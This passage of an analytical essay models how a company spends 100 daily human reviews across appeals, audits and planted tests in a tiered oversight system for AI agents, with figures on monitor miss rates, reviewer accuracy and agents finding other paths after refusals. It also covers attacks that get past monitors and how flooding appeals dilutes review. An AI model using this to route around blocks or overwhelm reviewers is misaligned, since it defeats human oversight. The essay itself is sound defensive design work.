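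The fourth rung, where agents look for another path after a refusal, settles more blocks than the human reviewers do. The assumption that agents find one after 4 in 7 refusals comes from the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, which contains only seven refusals. If the ratio is the same for harmful and harmless actions, 189 disputed blocks remain, of which about 171 are harmless and 18 harmful. Reviewers could review every appeal only if agents found another path after about 77% of blocks.

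The ratio also implies that agents replace about 24 harmful actions a day with something else. The example treats these replacements as safe. If they were all equally harmful, a monitor that misses 17% would miss about four more a day, on top of the 8.5 it already misses.

The automated look doesn't reject any appeals, because about nine in ten are justified. It mainly prepares the case. Jarmak recommends that every escalation state who owns the decision, what is at stake, the evidence, the options and a recommended action. It should also explain why automation couldn't decide, what is on hold and what will restart it. Merging duplicates lets each review settle more blocks. If the average appeal covered 1.5 blocks, 100 reviews would settle about 150 of the 189, but a mistaken release would also let more actions through.

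The panel handles actions whose loss would be about 500 times that of a wrongful block. One careful reviewer should release such an action only if its chance of harm before review is below 3.7%. If two careful reviewers must both agree to release it and their mistakes are independent, the limit rises to 42%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is only 6.6%, so an average flag, with a 9.4% chance of harm, should stay blocked. The two members should therefore decide separately and, if possible, look at different evidence. The totals below leave out panel cases, which are too few to affect them.

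Jarmak would keep human approval permanently for irreversible actions that could do widespread damage. Failures of these actions may be too rare for a company ever to collect enough cases to justify removing the approval requirement.

### Three ways to spend 100 reviews

The company could use all its reviews on the highest-scored flags, use them all on appeals, or divide them. In this example it divides them, with 60 for appeals, 30 for audits of passed actions and 10 for planted tests. This split is an illustration, not a recommended ratio.

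As before, the careful reviewer recognises 95% of harmful actions and the weaker one 13.6%, and both release 95% of harmless ones. The company also needs scores to rank the flags, but its monitor doesn't produce them. So we assume, as in the earlier example, that 140 of the 441 flags each have a 25% chance of being harmful and the rest about 2%.

| Use of the 100 reviews | Wrongful blocks lifted a day | Harmful actions released a day, careful / weaker | Wrongful passes found a year, careful / weaker | Direct evidence of reviewer accuracy |
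|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored flags | 31 | 0.5 / 9.3 | 0 / 0 | None |
| Appeals | 86 | 0.5 / 8.1 | 0 / 0 | None |
| 60 appeals, 30 audits, 10 tests | 52 | 0.3 / 4.9 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 200 test results every 20 days |

The first row is low because many of those reviews come too late to matter. The 100 highest-scored flags contain 75 harmless actions, and reviewers approve 71 of them. But in four cases out of seven the agent has already found another way, so only 31 approvals unblock any work. For the same reason, fewer harmful approvals lead to an action.

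Removing the solved cases first would help, but not enough. If careful reviewers checked the 100 most suspicious of the 189 disputed blocks, they would lift 80 wrongful blocks and release 0.8 harmful actions. Weaker reviewers would release about 14 harmful actions.

Scores are more useful when reviewers start with the least suspicious appeals. Reviewing the 100 least suspicious would lift 93 wrongful blocks and release only 0.1 harmful actions with careful reviewers, or 1.9 with weaker ones. The appeals row assumes reviewers pick appeals at random, so a company with reliable scores could do better than that row shows.

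This comparison again counts one harmful release as 50 wrongful blocks. Careful reviewers who spend all their time on random appeals then provide a net benefit equal to undoing about 63 wrongful blocks a day. In the mixed plan, the benefit from their appeals is about 38. For weaker reviewers the figures are −320 and −192, and the mixed plan does less damage only because they decide fewer appeals. If they decided all 189, they would release about 15 of the 18 harmful actions. With weaker reviewers, the company would be better off leaving everything blocked, but without test cases it might not know which kind of reviewer it has.

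### What the tests are worth

With ten planted harmful actions a day, the company could almost always tell the careful reviewer from the weaker one on the first day, because the careful reviewer would catch nine or ten and the weaker one usually one or two. If the careful reviewer had caught 190 of 200 after 20 days, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be about 91% to 97%.

With careful reviewers, spending ten reviews a day on appeals is worth as much as avoiding about 6.3 wrongful blocks. Stopping a weaker reviewer from hearing 100 appeals a day is worth as much as avoiding 320. One day of testing is therefore expected to make up for the ten lost appeal reviews within a day if there is at least a 2% chance that the reviewers are that weak.

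The tests also give the company a pass mark. With 9.4% of appeals harmful, the benefit of hearing an average appeal equals the expected damage when

0.906 × 0.95 = 0.094 × 50 × (1 − h)

so h is about 82%. To be reasonably sure that reviewers are above this, the company would want them to catch at least 175 of 200 planted cases.

Planted cases can make reviewers look more accurate than they would be without them. Adding ten to 60 appeals raises the harmful share from 9% to 22%, and people tend to be better at noticing harm when it is more common. If the company stopped planting cases, accuracy might fall. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying past near misses as well as invented failures. For each near miss, people first take plenty of time to work out the right answer, and the company then compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

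### What the audits are worth

The 30 audits are score-weighted, so actions with higher risk scores are more likely to be picked. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this method for estimating how much harmful content a platform's users see. The risk score affects only which items get sampled and is never used as evidence that an item breaks the rules. Suppose half the audits cover the 8,101 actions that the reasoning monitor cleared and half cover the 91,458 that the filter passed, with the results weighted as in the earlier audit example. Careful auditors would then find a wrongful pass about every 104 days. After a year, the standard error of the estimated number of wrongful passes would be 7.9 a day, almost as large as the true number, 8.5 a day.

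The audits are worthwhile only if the company uses what they find to prevent many similar wrongful passes. Reviewers could instead handle thirty more appeals a day, which would be worth as much as preventing about 19 wrongful blocks. For each wrongful pass the audits find, the company therefore gives up as much as it would gain by preventing about 1,940 wrongful blocks, or about 39 harmful actions.

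Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode suggest that this is possible. Anthropic reports that, on attacks it had never seen, the strengthened monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The same change in the example company's monitor would prevent a net 3.4 harmful passes a day and make up for the reviews spent on one find in under two weeks. However, Anthropic had a whole set of successful attacks to learn from, and a single audit result would rarely lead to such a broad improvement.

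A better score would make each wrongful pass much cheaper to find. Suppose a second monitor, with evidence the first one lacks, rechecks every passed action and flags half of the 8.5 harmful ones and 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 402 actions in total. If 15 of the 30 audits covered these flagged actions and 15 covered the rest, careful auditors would find a wrongful pass about once a week. Finding each one would cost the company as much as about 2.5 harmful actions. But the standard error after a year would be 8.8, slightly worse than before, because any harmful action found among the other 99,157 would still represent thousands of unaudited actions.

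The IRS study mentioned earlier supports sampling this way. In it, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) compared methods of choosing 600 audits a year from more than 10,000 US tax returns.

| Method | Underpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| Weighted by predicted underpayment | $41.5 million | 0.4% |
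| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

Weighted sampling found only about 5% less money than pure targeting and nearly eliminated the average error. But its estimates varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 31% compared with 15% for random sampling. About 62% of the returns it selected understated the tax owed by at least $200. The company's estimates would be much less stable, because only about one in 3,000 of its weighted audits would reveal harm.

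### When harm is ten times rarer or more common

The next table varies the number of harmful actions and keeps the monitor and reviewers the same. The net values are in wrongful blocks per day and assume that all 100 reviews go to random appeals. Under the mixed plan, the appeals are worth 60% as much. The last column assumes 30 audits a day by careful auditors.

| Harmful actions a day | Appeals a day | Net value, careful | Net value, weaker | Days between wrongful passes found |
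|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 173 | +91 | +50 | 1,035 |
| 50 | 189 | +63 | −320 | 104 |
| 500 | 348 | −81 | −2,159 | 10 |

Even the weaker reviewer does more good than damage when harm is very rare. When harm is common, about half of all appeals concern harmful actions, and even careful reviewers do more damage than good by deciding average appeals. They should then hear only appeals with strong independent evidence that the action is harmless, and leave the other actions blocked.

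The company could easily miss a rise from 5 to 50 harmful actions a day, since appeals would increase by only 9% and audits would take months to find anything. If the reviewers are careful, the share of appeals they reject would reveal it sooner, by rising from about 6% to 13%.

### When agents appeal every block

If agents stop looking for safer paths and appeal all 441 blocks, the chance that a reviewer hears any one appeal falls from 53% to 23%. Reviewers still lift 86 wrongful blocks a day, but 314 harmless actions stay blocked instead of 85. If agents appeal everything but also keep looking for safer paths, only 37 of the 86 blocks that reviewers lift were still holding up work.

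The limit of 100 reviews prevents the extra appeals from increasing the number of harmful releases. Careful reviewers still release 0.5 harmful actions a day, and weaker reviewers still release 8. Without the limit, weaker reviewers would release about 36 of the 41.5 harmful actions. Fatigue could also make good reviewers worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes a formula under which one person with a capacity of 25 would catch 39% of the harmful actions among 189 appeals but only 28% among 441.

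The company can prevent most of this by accepting an agent's appeal only after the agent has tried a safer path. Users with an urgent deadline should still be able to appeal immediately.

### The ladder as a procedure

1. Let listed harmless actions run, refuse forbidden ones, and send the rest to the fast filter.
2. Send everything the filter blocks to the reasoning monitor. If the monitor gives no verdict in time, keep the action blocked.
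3. Tell the agent why it was refused and let it look for a safer path. After three refusals in a row, tell the user, who can appeal.
4. Have software collect the facts, merge duplicate appeals and send the few high-stakes cases to the two-person panel.
5. Hear the least suspicious appeals first, but move urgent ones forward. Each release covers one action, and an appeal that nobody hears in time expires with the action still blocked.
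6. Start with a split such as 60 appeals, 30 audits and 10 planted tests. Before relying on the ladder, put a real rejection through it, as Jarmak recommends, to check that the person responsible can actually stop the action.
7. Record the measurements that Reid and colleagues list: the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each case, the shares of cases escalated and overridden, and the share of planted errors caught.
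8. Review the split every 20 working days, and sooner if one of the measurements below changes sharply.

The thresholds come from the example's assumed losses and error rates, so another company would need to calculate its own.

| Measurement | What to change |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer than 82% of planted harmful actions | Stop hearing average appeals and give the remaining cases more time and evidence |
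| Reviewers catch at least 175 of 200, and justified appeals expire unheard | Move five daily tests and some audits to appeals |
| Reviewers who pass the tests reject more than 30% of appeals | Move reviews from appeals to audits, and release only with strong independent evidence |
| Audits find two wrongful passes within 30 days | Move 20 reviews from appeals to audits of similar actions |
| The agent's model, its tools or the monitor changes | Double the planted tests for a week, taking the reviews from appeals |
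| Appeals keep exceeding the budget although reviewers pass the tests | Slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers |

With 50 harmful actions a day, careful auditors would have about a 3% chance of finding two wrongful passes in a given 30-day period. If harm became ten times more common, the chance would rise to about 79%.
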